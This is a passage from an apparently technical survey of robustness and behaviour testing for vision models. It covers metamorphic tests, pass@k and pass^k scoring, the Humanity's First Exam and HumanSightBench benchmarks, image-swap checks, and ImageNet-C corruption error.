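where T′ does to the boxes what T does to the image. Suppose a box has its left edge at 10, its right edge at 50, its top at 20 and its bottom at 60, measured in pixels from the top left corner. Shifting the image 8 pixels to the right should move the left and right edges to 18 and 58. Mirroring an image 100 pixels wide should move them to 50 and 90. *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (2019) applies such relations to mirrored and rotated images.

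Predicted boxes rarely match the expected ones to the pixel, so testers measure overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. The same shift lowers the IoU more for a small object than for a large one. If a box is 2 pixels too far right and 2 too low, the IoU is 0.92 for a nearby sign 100 pixels square but 0.68 for a distant sign 20 pixels square. A test that requires an IoU of at least 0.7 would therefore pass the detector on the nearby sign and fail it on the distant one.

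Testers can also add objects. Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, describe MetaOD, a program that pastes an extra object into a photograph where it doesn't overlap anything else. The detector should still find everything it found before:

D(photograph with added object) − (box for the added object) = D(photograph).

MetaOD found 38,345 violations in 292,206 images across eight detectors, four of them commercial services. In one street scene, a cyclist and several cars disappeared from the output after MetaOD inserted a vehicle elsewhere in the picture. MetaOD inserted objects at positions that were likely to cause errors, so the overall rate of 13% is not an estimate for ordinary photographs.

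Wang and Su left the added object out of the comparison because a badly blended paste could be hard to recognise for reasons unrelated to normal use. *MultiTest* (2024), which tests systems that combine cameras with laser scanners, also requires the system to find the new object. This checks more, but it needs convincing pictures. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) deals with vehicles that share what they see, and discards a scene if no single vehicle's detector can find the altered object. The filter removes botched scenes, but it may also remove realistic, hard-to-detect objects that are worth testing.

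### Vision Checklist

*Vision Checklist* (Du, Legastelois and colleagues, 2022) adapts the checklist idea to image classifiers. Its program cuts an image into square patches and applies one of four operators: rotating patches in place, covering them with a blank background, blurring them, or shuffling them.

The tests differ in where they change the image or why. Some alter patches at random, while others compare changes at the centre of the image with changes around the edge. Counterfactual tests find the regions that most influence the model and fill them in. Adversarial tests compute a small change designed to produce a wrong answer. Out-of-distribution tests alter features such as the background. The last type uses heat maps to show which parts of the image influenced the model.

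A template turns an operator and a test type into a testable claim, such as "if the program rotates a random p% of the patches, q% of the resulting images should keep their original label." The user chooses p and q. With p = 50 and q = 90, a model tested on 1,000 images passes if at least 900 keep their label. The user can also raise p in steps to find where the model starts to fail.

Du and colleagues altered patches of images to compare a vision transformer, which processes images as patches, with ResNet-50, an older type of network. On three collections of small photographs, covering patches hurt performance more than rotating or blurring them, and changes at the centre hurt it more than changes at the edge. The transformer withstood the changes better. On medical images, both models were very sensitive to covering the centre.

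It is hard to say whether that sensitivity is a fault, because the model should change its answer if the blank patches hide the tumour. Du and colleagues take the drop on everyday photographs as a sign that the model was using the right part of the picture, although the drop would count as a failure under the template. Testers need to decide in advance which result would be bad. For covered patches, they could have people label the covered images and keep only those that people can still recognise.

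A smaller weakness is that the charts comparing the two models show the share of altered images each model labelled correctly, which also depends on its accuracy on the unaltered ones. Part of the transformer's lead could therefore come from higher baseline accuracy. Counting how many labels changed, as the template does, would separate the effect of the alterations from that baseline difference.

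### Robots that follow written instructions

Metamorphic relations also work when the output is a movement. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and returns commands for a robot. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models on two simulated robots, with tasks such as picking up an object or placing it in a container.

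The usual test is a program that checks the final state, such as whether the robot is holding the apple. Valle and colleagues added five relations between a change to the test and the resulting path of the robot's hand. The path should stay about the same if the tester replaces "pick" with "grab", adds an object away from the target, or slightly changes the lighting. It should change if the instruction becomes "Don't pick the apple". If the tester moves the apple, the path should change roughly in proportion, so this relation sets lower and upper limits on the change.

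The researchers compared two paths using the Fréchet distance. This is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other to the end, with neither ever turning back. They tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres on 9,320 altered versions of runs that had passed the final-state check.

| Threshold | Failed both | Failed only the final-state check | Violated only a relation | Share of runs violating a relation |
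|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 3,655 | 640 | 3,527 | 77% |
| 0.2 m | 2,519 | 1,776 | 1,991 | 48% |
| 0.3 m | 1,418 | 2,877 | 882 | 25% |

The last column is a poor measure of how good the robots are, because Valle and colleagues set the thresholds at about the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis. Violation rates near 80%, 50% and 20% were therefore to be expected. For a real robot, the threshold should be based on the job, such as the clearance between the arm and the nearest shelf, and on how much the path varies when the robot repeats the same instruction.

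The failures that only one method caught are more informative. In a sample of 192 failures that experts reviewed, the relations exposed collisions, unsteady movements and needlessly long paths, which a final-state check overlooks if the apple ends up in the right place. The final-state check caught unfinished tasks. Adding an unrelated object caused the most violations in most combinations of model and task. But the added object was only 10 centimetres from the target, so some of the detours may have been sensible.

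### A suite for a stop-sign detector

Suppose a company's stop-sign detector for cars has an average precision of 0.95 on a held-out test set of 2,000 street photographs containing 1,200 stop signs. To calculate this, a tester ranks the detector's boxes by confidence and gradually lowers the cut-off for accepting them. As the cut-off falls, recall, the share of real signs found, rises, while precision, the share of accepted boxes that are right, usually drops. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and a perfect detector scores 1.

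The car acts on any box with a confidence of at least 0.5, so the company runs its unit-style tests at that cut-off. All signs in the tests are at least 40 pixels wide. The last four tests start from 500 photographs in which the detector found the sign. The results are invented.

| Test | Type | A case passes if the detector... | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sign in daylight | Minimum functionality | finds the sign | 99% of 200 | 99.5%, pass |
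| Other red signs | Minimum functionality | reports no stop sign | 98% of 200 | 98.5%, pass |
| Photograph 20% darker | Invariance | still finds the sign | 98% of 500 | 98.8%, pass |
| Photograph shifted 8 pixels | Shifted box | moves the box 8 pixels, with an IoU of at least 0.7 | 98% of 500 | 98.2%, pass |
| Small sticker on the rim | Invariance | still finds the sign | 95% of 500 | 81%, fail |
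| Sign painted out, pole left | Directional | no longer reports a sign | 98% of 500 | 86%, fail |

Average precision did not reveal the sticker problem because only 12 of the 1,200 signs in the held-out set have stickers. If the detector misses 19% of those, it misses about two signs, which lowers recall by 0.2 points.

Even a held-out set full of stickers might not have revealed the whole problem. In 70 of the 95 sticker failures, the detector drew the right box but gave it a confidence between 0.3 and 0.5. Average precision depends on how the boxes rank, so these boxes still raise it as long as few false ones score higher, even though the car ignores them all. Surgical ink had a similar effect on the melanoma classifier, which still ranked moles fairly well even though the scores of dozens of them crossed the cut-off.

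In the painted-out test, the detector reported a stop sign in 70 photographs where only the pole remained. It may have learned that a pole at a junction usually carries a sign, a shortcut that works on the held-out set if few of its photographs show a bare pole. Or the painting may have left a visible outline. To check, the company can inspect the 70 photographs and also paint over patches of wall in photographs that never contained a stop sign. If the detector reports signs there too, the editing is probably the cause.

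More training pictures of signs with stickers might fix one of the two failures, while the other calls for pictures of junctions with bare poles. An average precision of 0.95 would not have shown the company that it needed either set.

### When a test gives the wrong verdict

A seemingly harmless change to an image can alter the correct answer. Mirroring is a fair test for a pedestrian detector, but it reverses the letters on a stop sign, producing a sign that no driver will see. Rosenfeld and colleagues rotated images by 30 degrees in a dataset that includes the question "Is the squirrel climbing up?", whose answer could change with the tilt.

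*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) measured how often altering a test input also changes the right answer. The researchers altered images and questions for vision-language models and filtered out changes that seemed likely to affect the right answer. In 148,314 of the remaining cases, a model's output no longer matched the reference answer. A separate AI judge confirmed 81.7% of these as failures, so counting every mismatch as a failure would have overstated the total. In 14.8%, the right answer had changed, and most of the rest were unusable inputs or correct answers worded differently.

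Two changes that each leave the answer the same can also alter it when combined. For example, a photograph shows four people and the question is "Are there at least three people?" The answer stays yes if one person is removed or if the question becomes "Are there more than three people?", but both changes together make it no. Duan and colleagues found this in 8.3% of the cases where they had altered both image and question and the output no longer matched.

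Before it received the model's output, the judge that confirmed failures for VLTest decided whether the right answer had changed. Human reviewers can work in the same order, so that they aren't tempted to excuse a wrong output by calling the picture unclear. The judge also made mistakes. People who checked samples of the failures it confirmed agreed with about 89% to 95% of them, depending on the task and the kind of failure.

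A model can also pass an invariance test by being consistently wrong. A detector that never reports anything passes every such test, since its output never changes. Ahuja and colleagues point out that a violated relation shows a fault but does not guarantee that either answer is right. A detector that misses a bicycle in the original photograph but finds it in the darker one violates the relation, even though its second answer is correct. Starting from cases the model gets right, as in the stop-sign suite, removes this problem but requires labels.

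Consistency is still useful evidence where there are no labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that models were far more likely to be right on questions where small changes did not alter their answers. A team could use consistency to decide which images people should check first, but a stable answer may still be wrong.

A suite covers only what its writers thought to test. Commercial sentiment programs passed CheckList's simplest fairness test, with sentences such as "I am a black woman", but Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the programs were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". In their experiment with 18 people, participants given a list of capabilities tested seven or eight each, compared with about three for those without it. A list for street photographs might include weather, distance, damage and partly hidden objects. A team can add a test for every weak slice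 it confirms and every failure that users report. Programs can also search for combinations of changes, as *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) does for robots that look for rubbish, but people still choose which changes and relations the search may use.

### Tests of the code around the model

Ordinary unit tests still matter, because a vision system contains plenty of code that loads photographs, resizes them and draws boxes. Such a test might check that a function returns a table of the right dimensions, and it can run before anyone has trained a model.

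Some faults in this code produce no error message. *Beyond Accuracy* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a developer whose model always reported zero loss and 100% accuracy. The developer had passed the model's single output through a function that scales outputs to add up to 1, so the output was always 1 and the loss was always 0. A short test of the loss function on a wrong answer would have exposed the mistake.

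Wang and colleagues examined 9,129 open-source deep-learning projects and found that 68% had no unit tests. In a sample of projects that did, 56% had tests associated with fewer than 30% of their files. More than 70% of the tests dealt with network layers or utility code such as data loading. The projects all used TensorFlow, a programming library, and came from a catalogue of published research, so commercial products may differ. The share without unit tests may also be higher than 68%, because the researchers counted a project as having them if "test" appeared in the name or path of any Python file. Research projects often give that name to the script that measures accuracy.

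A code test and a behaviour test can fail for the same reason, but the code test makes the cause easier to find. Suppose the car's software reads the colour channels of each photograph in the wrong order, so red signs reach the detector as blue. The plain-sign test would probably fail, and the company might spend weeks collecting more training photographs. A code test that loads one pure red pixel and checks that it is still red would point to the faulty function. The company should also test the suite's own code. If the function that calculates the expected boxes moves them 8 pixels left instead of right, a good detector will fail the shift test.

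## Tests of basic visual skills and consistency

Unlike a stop-sign detector, a vision-language model can be used for many tasks, such as counting pallets, reading a label or saying which switch a finger is pointing at. Its developers can't write a suite of tests for every task, but they can test a few basic skills that many tasks share.

Each of these tests pairs an image with a short question that mainly requires one skill and has one right answer. In a counting test, the model might have to say how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. In a pointing test, it has to identify what a drawn arrow or an outstretched finger points to, and in a tracing test, it has to find where one of several crossing lines ends. In a colour test, it might have to count the rings that are the same colour as a marked ring.

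Reading tests work best when the text is unexpected. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin et al., 2026) showed four models a jagged speech bubble containing the letters "cirto". All four read it as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", on each of three tries. They probably supplied the word that usually appears in such a bubble, and a test with the correct spelling would not have revealed this.

Questions with only one right answer are hard to write. A tester who asks how many cars are in a street scene has to decide whether to count a car half outside the frame, or one with only its bumper showing behind a lorry. In a pilot, Su and colleagues found that many apparent errors of perception came from ambiguous questions. They listed the common ambiguities and edited each question until different people understood it the same way.

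### Why one try is not enough

A vision-language model usually picks each word partly at random from likely candidates, so its answer to the same question can vary between runs. A single correct answer shows that the model can answer the question correctly, but not how often it will.

Testers ask the same question several times and report either pass@k, the probability that at least one of k tries is correct, or pass^k, the probability that all k are. If a model is right 90% of the time and its tries are independent, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass^4 is 66%. Pass@k suits tasks where someone can check several answers and keep a good one, while pass^k suits products that act on every answer.

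Nobody knows a model's true success rate, so testers estimate both measures from n runs, of which c were correct:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. Suppose a model is right on five of six runs. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six, and five of them leave out the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but that shortcut overestimates consistency on average. With six runs, the possible scores for one question are:

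| Correct runs out of 6 | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model that is right half the time gets full marks on pass@4 and nothing on pass^4.

### Humanity's First Exam

The most thorough test of this kind is Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It has 544 questions that people find easy, 316 with images and 228 with text only. The researchers ran each question six times on 18 models.

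The questions come in 136 families of four, each with a "seed" question and three variants. The variants change names, wording or layout but need the same skill and reasoning. In one family, the seed asks for the colour of the second letter of every word in a picture. One variant asks about the third letter of each word on a neon sign, and another about the vowels in a phrase. The right answer differs each time, so this is not an invariance test, in which the answer should stay the same. The model must also read the words and pick out the right letters, so the questions don't test colour alone.

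Kelly and colleagues wrote the questions to expose failures. In May and June 2026, they tried each seed question four times on five models current at the time and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. This left 321 seeds. They then wrote four variants of each seed, and every variant also had to get at least one wrong answer, which left 315 families of seeds and variants.

Next, four people answered each seed using only pen and paper. The researchers dropped 64 families because fewer than three people had solved the seed. They removed another 115 after an audit for unclear questions and wrong reference answers, a large share of them because of questions that people had already solved. Finally, they cut each family from five questions to four by dropping a variant that the audit had flagged or, if there was none, the variant that was easiest for models.

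The main score, family pass^4, is the probability that a model gets all four questions right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. It multiplies the pass^4 scores of the four questions:

family pass^4 = pass^4(question 1) × pass^4(question 2) × pass^4(question 3) × pass^4(question 4)

If a model is right on every run of three questions and on five of six runs of the fourth, it scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3, or 33%, for that family. The table shows average scores over all questions or families for five of the 18 models.

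| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 | Family pass^4, vision only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 91.9% | 81.7% | 56.8% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 4.1% |

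OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite worst. A refusal counted as a failure, which mattered mainly for Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0% on family pass^4, and would have scored 67.4% if the researchers had counted its refusals and cut-off answers as correct.

### Where the best model's errors fall

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, its chance of 16 correct answers in a row would be 0.978 to the 16th power, or about 70%. Its actual score is 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a few places.

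The model's errors are concentrated mainly in particular questions. Its pass@1, pass@4 and pass^4 scores are almost equal, which can happen only if it gets nearly every question always right or always wrong. The published scores imply that it failed all six runs on about 11 of the 544 questions, and that those questions account for about 90% of its errors. Errors cluster much less by family. If failures on the four questions in a family were unrelated, family pass^4 would be 0.975 to the fourth power, or 90.4%, only two points below the actual score.

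What a developer can do about an error depends on whether the model makes it every time. Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer would help with a question it gets right on four runs out of six, but not with one it always gets wrong. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions a model never got right, and the other half from answers that varied.

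A low family pass^4 can reflect inability as well as inconsistency. Kelly and colleagues argue that top models rarely lack the ability, because they score 99% to 100% on family pass@4. But that measure requires only one correct answer in 16, on any of the four questions. A model that always fails one question and always solves the other three gets 100% on family pass@4 and zero on family pass^4. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the gap between the two measures comes mostly from questions it always fails.

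Different models also tend to fail the same question. In one family of four questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 runs of that variant, compared with 11 on the other three questions combined. A tester who sees a result like this should first check the reference answer. The researchers had checked this one by hand, so the models probably share a weakness.

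On the final 136 seeds, people answered correctly 90.8% of the time, less often than the best model, even though the researchers had selected seeds that people could solve. The reviewer judged all 50 human errors to be slips. If such slips were random, a person would answer 16 questions in a row correctly only about 21% of the time. People did not answer the variants or repeat any question, so their consistency is unknown, but 92.4% may well be better than most people would manage.

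However, people and models have different weaknesses. Across the 315 original seeds, people did best on vision, at 84%, and worst on arithmetic and symbols, at 76%. On the final seeds, the models averaged 83% on vision and 98% on arithmetic and symbols.

### Perception errors and extra reasoning

Claude Fable 5.2, one of the tested models, attributed 73% of the wrong answers to misperceived images. The most common errors it identified were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting (23%), and more than half of the miscounts were close to the correct number. A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, chose the same cause in 84% of cases and attributed 72% of the wrong answers to misperception. The two weakest models produced a third of all the wrong answers, so the 73% figure describes the whole group better than it describes the best models.

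Many models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers can set how much. More reasoning helped greatly with text and symbols but little with images. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on arithmetic and symbols, and from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Averaged over the 18 models, the gain was 1.9 points for counting objects and 28.5 points for following strict instructions, such as a ban on a certain word. A likely reason is that reasoning can catch a calculation error but can't recover a detail the model missed in the image.

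Some models did not follow this pattern. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 35.9% to 55.7% on vision, while Gemini 4 Hydrogen fell from 62.1% to 47.9%. The margin of error on most of these scores is more than ten points either way because there are only 51 vision families, so a developer would need to try both settings on images from the intended product.

### HumanSightBench

HumanSightBench, also from November 2026, reports much worse results. Su's team, mostly at the Chinese company ByteDance, collected 2,876 questions about images, and the best of eight models answered 65.6% of them correctly at least once in three tries.

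The researchers included a question only if it had clear wording, a single right answer and evidence for that answer in the image. Three people also had to give that answer independently within 60 seconds each, and nobody should be able to guess it from the text alone. People could zoom in on the image but not crop or enhance it. The researchers then removed questions that models already handled well.

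OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, but its results varied widely by skill:

| Skill | Questions | GPT-6 Astra, pass@3 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 131 | 27.5% |
| Reading the content of a text | 137 | 45.3% |
| Judging direction from a given viewpoint | 108 | 56.5% |
| Colour | 156 | 65.4% |
| Mirror images | 64 | 79.7% |
| Tracing a line | 25 | 84.0% |
| Recognising shapes | 247 | 89.9% |

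No other model beat 27.5% on counting. The score for line tracing rests on 25 questions, so each one is worth four points.

GPT-6 Astra also scored 96.8% on Humanity's First Exam on a single try, so a difference in models can't explain the gap between the two benchmarks. The choice of measure can't explain it either, because pass@3 is more lenient than a single try and should have raised the HumanSightBench score. Text-only questions make up 42% of Humanity's First Exam, which accounts for some of the difference. But GPT-6 Astra's family pass^4 on the exam's vision questions was 73.9%, and family pass^4 is a far stricter measure than pass@3.

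Most of the gap must come from the questions. Humanity's First Exam set a low bar for calling a question hard for models. A seed that all five models answered correctly 95% of the time would still have had a 64% chance of at least one error in 20 tries. Su and colleagues removed questions that models had mastered, but don't state which models they used or what counted as mastery. If they used GPT-6 Astra, the filter would have removed many of the questions that model could answer and lowered its score.

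Some HumanSightBench questions may also be harder for people than the rules suggest. One asks how many rings in a picture have exactly the same colour as a marked ring, and the answer is 106. To finish within 60 seconds, three people would each have to independently find and count almost two matching rings per second without a mistake. GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 in separate runs, which suggests that it was estimating, but many people might estimate too.

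Neither set gives a failure rate for ordinary use, because both teams selected questions that models fail. A developer can't infer from HumanSightBench that GPT-6 Astra would miscount the objects in nearly three out of four everyday photographs. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, a team would need a random sample of questions from its own users, including the many that every model gets right.

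### Test batteries from psychology

Psychologists have long used simple visual tasks to diagnose patients. A patient might compare the lengths of two lines, match a shape to a partly covered copy, or name an object from its outline. Healthy adults have already taken many of these tests, so a tester can compare a model's score with the range of their scores.

Between August and November 2024, researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 51 tests of basic visual skills, with 1,586 images. All three models named ordinary objects about as well as people or better, but did badly at comparing simple lines and recognising overlapping shapes. On 16 to 18 of the 50 tests with a full range of human scores, each model scored more than two standard deviations below the human average, a common threshold for impairment in patients. A healthy person would score that low on about one of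 the 50 by chance.

That threshold can exaggerate small differences, because when nearly everyone gets a perfect score, even a few mistakes put a model below it. The models tested are also two years old. The pattern has held up better than the scores, since most of the errors current models make on Humanity's First Exam are still errors in perception.

Other experiments alter pictures to find out which features a network uses to recognise them. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks on altered versions of 240 pictures. According to the Swiss news report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (Südostschweiz, 2026), some versions were black silhouettes and others showed only a texture, such as fur. A third type filled the frame with many small copies of the object, which kept its details but destroyed its outline.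 No network matched the pattern of human results across all conditions, and the networks did worse than people whenever the silhouette was the only clue.

*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* reports a similar result, using test pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. When the pictures had no shading to show depth, five leading networks classified 35% of them by shape, compared with 87% for people. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers told people whether to name the shape or the texture. But the networks named either the shape or the texture in only about 61% of trials, so the instruction alone can't explain the gap.

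Networks do not necessarily depend on texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) removes one feature at a time instead of using images in which two features conflict. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original performance when a filter smoothed away surface texture, and 83% when the researchers cut each picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces. A finer grid, which breaks up the small parts of an object, reduced performance most for both networks and people. A network may therefore recognise a cat mainly by inner details such as its eyes and nose, which remain after smoothing but are missing from a silhouette. A team whose cameras often film people against a bright window should test silhouettes directly, because good results on smoothed images would not show that the model can recognise a person from an outline alone.

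### Removing or swapping the image

A vision-language model can sometimes answer a question about an image without using the image. Su and colleagues therefore checked each question on its own and removed or rewrote any that could be answered from the wording or common knowledge.

The same check matters in medicine, where questions often include the patient's history. Suppose a question describes a 70-year-old smoker who is losing weight and coughing up blood, and asks what the chest X-ray shows. A lung tumour is a good guess even without the X-ray. If a model gets 80% of such questions right with the images and 62% without them, the images add only 18 points, and the 80% is a poor measure of its ability to read X-rays. The tester should also count how often the model describes a finding when there is no image, instead of pointing out that the X-ray is missing.

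Swapping images is a stricter test. The tester pairs an X-ray that shows a mass with one that doesn't, and asks "Does this X-ray show a mass?" about both, with the same patient history. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer twice, so it gets exactly one image in each pair right. Suppose a model is right on 150 of 200 images, arranged in 100 pairs. It may have got both images right in 50 pairs and given the same answer to both in the other 50. The overall score of 75% wouldn't show that swapping the image made no difference to the model's answer in half the pairs.

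This test is fair only if the question is about the image. If the tester asks for the most likely diagnosis instead, the history is legitimate evidence, and a doctor might still suspect cancer after seeing a clear X-ray. The tester should also run each version several times, because random variation in the answers could look like a response to the swap.

A model that passes a swap test has used the image, but it may have relied on the wrong feature. A model that recognises a collapsed lung by the chest drain would pass if only the treated patients' X-rays showed a drain. Pairing X-rays that all lack a drain would expose this shortcut. Asking the model to mark its evidence can also help, if the tester scores the mark separately from the answer. Su and colleagues describe a model that reportedly gave the right number when asked about a table of mobile phone masts, but marked the wrong place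 in the table.

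## Corruption tests with controlled image damage

A corruption test makes images harder to recognise without changing the scene they show. A program adds a measured amount of noise, blur, fog or other damage to labelled images, and the tester records how far the model's accuracy falls. The original labels stay valid as long as people could still recognise the object, so the tester can make dozens of new test sets from one without taking new photographs.

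### How ImageNet-C works

Most of this work builds on ImageNet-C, introduced in Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They took the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and wrote programs to apply 15 types of corruption. Three add noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four blur the picture (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four imitate weather and daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five severities, ranging from barely noticeable damage to an almost unrecognisable picture, so every image has 75 damaged versions. Developers are supposed to use these images only for testing, not for training.

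Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors on each one by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E(s) is the model's error rate at severity s and A(s) is AlexNet's, the corruption error is

CE = [E(1) + E(2) + E(3) + E(4) + E(5)] / [A(1) + A(2) + A(3) + A(4) + A(5)].

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

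A model that makes few errors on undamaged images starts with an advantage. The relative corruption error removes it by counting only the errors that the damage adds. With E(0) and A(0) for the error rates on undamaged images, it is

relative CE = [E(1) + … + E(5) − 5 × E(0)] / [A(1) + … + A(5) − 5 × A(0)].

The following example uses two corruptions and an invented model, but AlexNet's totals come from its published averages. All figures are error rates in per cent.

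| | Undamaged | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total for 1–5 | AlexNet's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 20 | 35 | 47 | 62 | 78 | 88 | 310 | 443 |
| Brightness | 20 | 21 | 23 | 27 | 32 | 37 | 140 | 282.5 |

The corruption error is 310/443, or 70.0%, for noise and 140/282.5, or 49.6%, for brightness, with a mean of 59.8%. For the relative version, the tester subtracts five times the percentage error on undamaged images from each total, which is 5 × 20 for the model and 5 × 43.5 for AlexNet. That gives 210/225.5, or 93.1%, for noise and 40/65, or 61.5%, for brightness, with a mean of 77.3%.

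The choice of baseline determines how much each corruption counts, although Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline would do. If a model's error rate falls by one point at every severity, its corruption error falls by 1.8 points for brightness and 1.1 for Gaussian noise, because AlexNet, the baseline, had a lower error rate on brightness. The same improvement lowers the relative corruption error by 7.7 points for brightness and 2.2 for noise. A team testing its own product would do better to weight the corruptions by how often it expects to see them.

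### From AlexNet to current models

The main finding in 2019 was that newer networks were more accurate but hardly more robust. ResNet-50, from 2015, had an mCE of 76.7%, well below AlexNet's 100%. Its relative mCE was 105.0%, so image damage raised its error rate slightly more than AlexNet's.

That conclusion depends on measuring the loss in percentage points. The published scores imply that ResNet-50 got about 39% of the damaged images right, compared with 76% of the undamaged ones, while AlexNet got 21% and 56.5%. ResNet-50 lost 37 points and AlexNet 35, but ResNet-50 kept about half of its accuracy and AlexNet only 37%. AlexNet had less accuracy to lose, and it was already misclassifying 92% of the images with impulse noise.

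The strongest networks have since improved on both measures. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) added results for many newer networks. The best, BEiTv2-L, had an mCE of 28.6% and a relative mCE of 29.7%, and lost fewer than ten points of accuracy on damaged images. Size alone doesn't explain this, since another network with twice as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) was slightly more accurate on undamaged images but lost 16 points.

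*DINOv3* (2025) compares several large networks whose main part stays fixed while researchers train a simple classifier on top, using undamaged ImageNet images.

| | Accuracy on undamaged images | ImageNet-C score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 33.0 |

DINOv3's score means it got at most about a fifth of the damaged images wrong, while ResNet-50 got about three fifths wrong. Choosing by ordinary accuracy would have favored SigLIP 2 over DINOv3, even though SigLIP 2 did much worse on damaged images. Small gaps between scores are less reliable, because D'Amour and colleagues found that identically trained models can score differently on ImageNet-C.

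*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applies corruption tests to vision-language models. It tests 11 open models with up to 30 billion parameters on 49 kinds of image change, most of them at three severities, for a total of 133 settings. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, Qwen3-VL-30B answered 90.7% of questions correctly when the images were undamaged. The published scores imply that damage lowered its accuracy by only about 1.7 points on average, but one setting lowered it by 29.4 points. Five of the 133 settings reduced its accuracy by more than a tenth.

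Qwen3-VL-30B had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 62.9% relative to Gemma-3-12B. This figure isn't comparable with those from ImageNet-C, which use AlexNet as the baseline. It also isn't strong evidence of robustness, because Qwen3-VL-30B made only 63% as many errors as Gemma on undamaged images. Its lead under damage was therefore about what its ordinary accuracy would suggest.

### Severity curves and breaking points

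A mean over five severities also doesn't show where a model starts to fail. To find that severity, a tester plots accuracy against severity and marks where accuracy drops below an agreed minimum. These two invented models have the same accuracy on undamaged images and the same 72% mean over the five severities, so they would also get the same corruption error.

| Severity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
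|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 90% | 84% | 78% | 72% | 66% | 60% |
| Model D | 90% | 89% | 88% | 86% | 62% | 35% |

If the product needs at least 80% accuracy, model C falls below the minimum between severities 1 and 2, and model D between 3 and 4. If 60% of the images in use have severity 1 damage, 30% severity 2 and 10% severity 3, model C would be right 81% of the time and model D 88.4%. For a camera whose images often have severity 5 damage, model C would be the better choice, though neither model would meet the minimum.

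The shape of the curve also matters for safety. Model C gets worse gradually, but model D loses 24 points between one severity level and the next, so fog slightly thicker than expected could make it perform poorly. Five severity levels are too few to locate such a drop precisely, so a tester who sees one should test more levels around it.

Severity levels also aren't comparable across corruptions. In Saxena and colleagues' tests, strong darkening lowered nine models' MMBench scores by an average of 1.6 points, while the lightest glass blur lowered them by 8.1. Light glass blur also did more harm than heavy glass blur. After such a result, the tester should look at the images before blaming the model, because the program's higher severity settings may not produce more visible damage.

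Mirroring the images lowered scores by 6.9 points, but some of that drop may come from the test rather than the models, because mirroring changes the correct answer to questions about left and right.

### Damage in physical units

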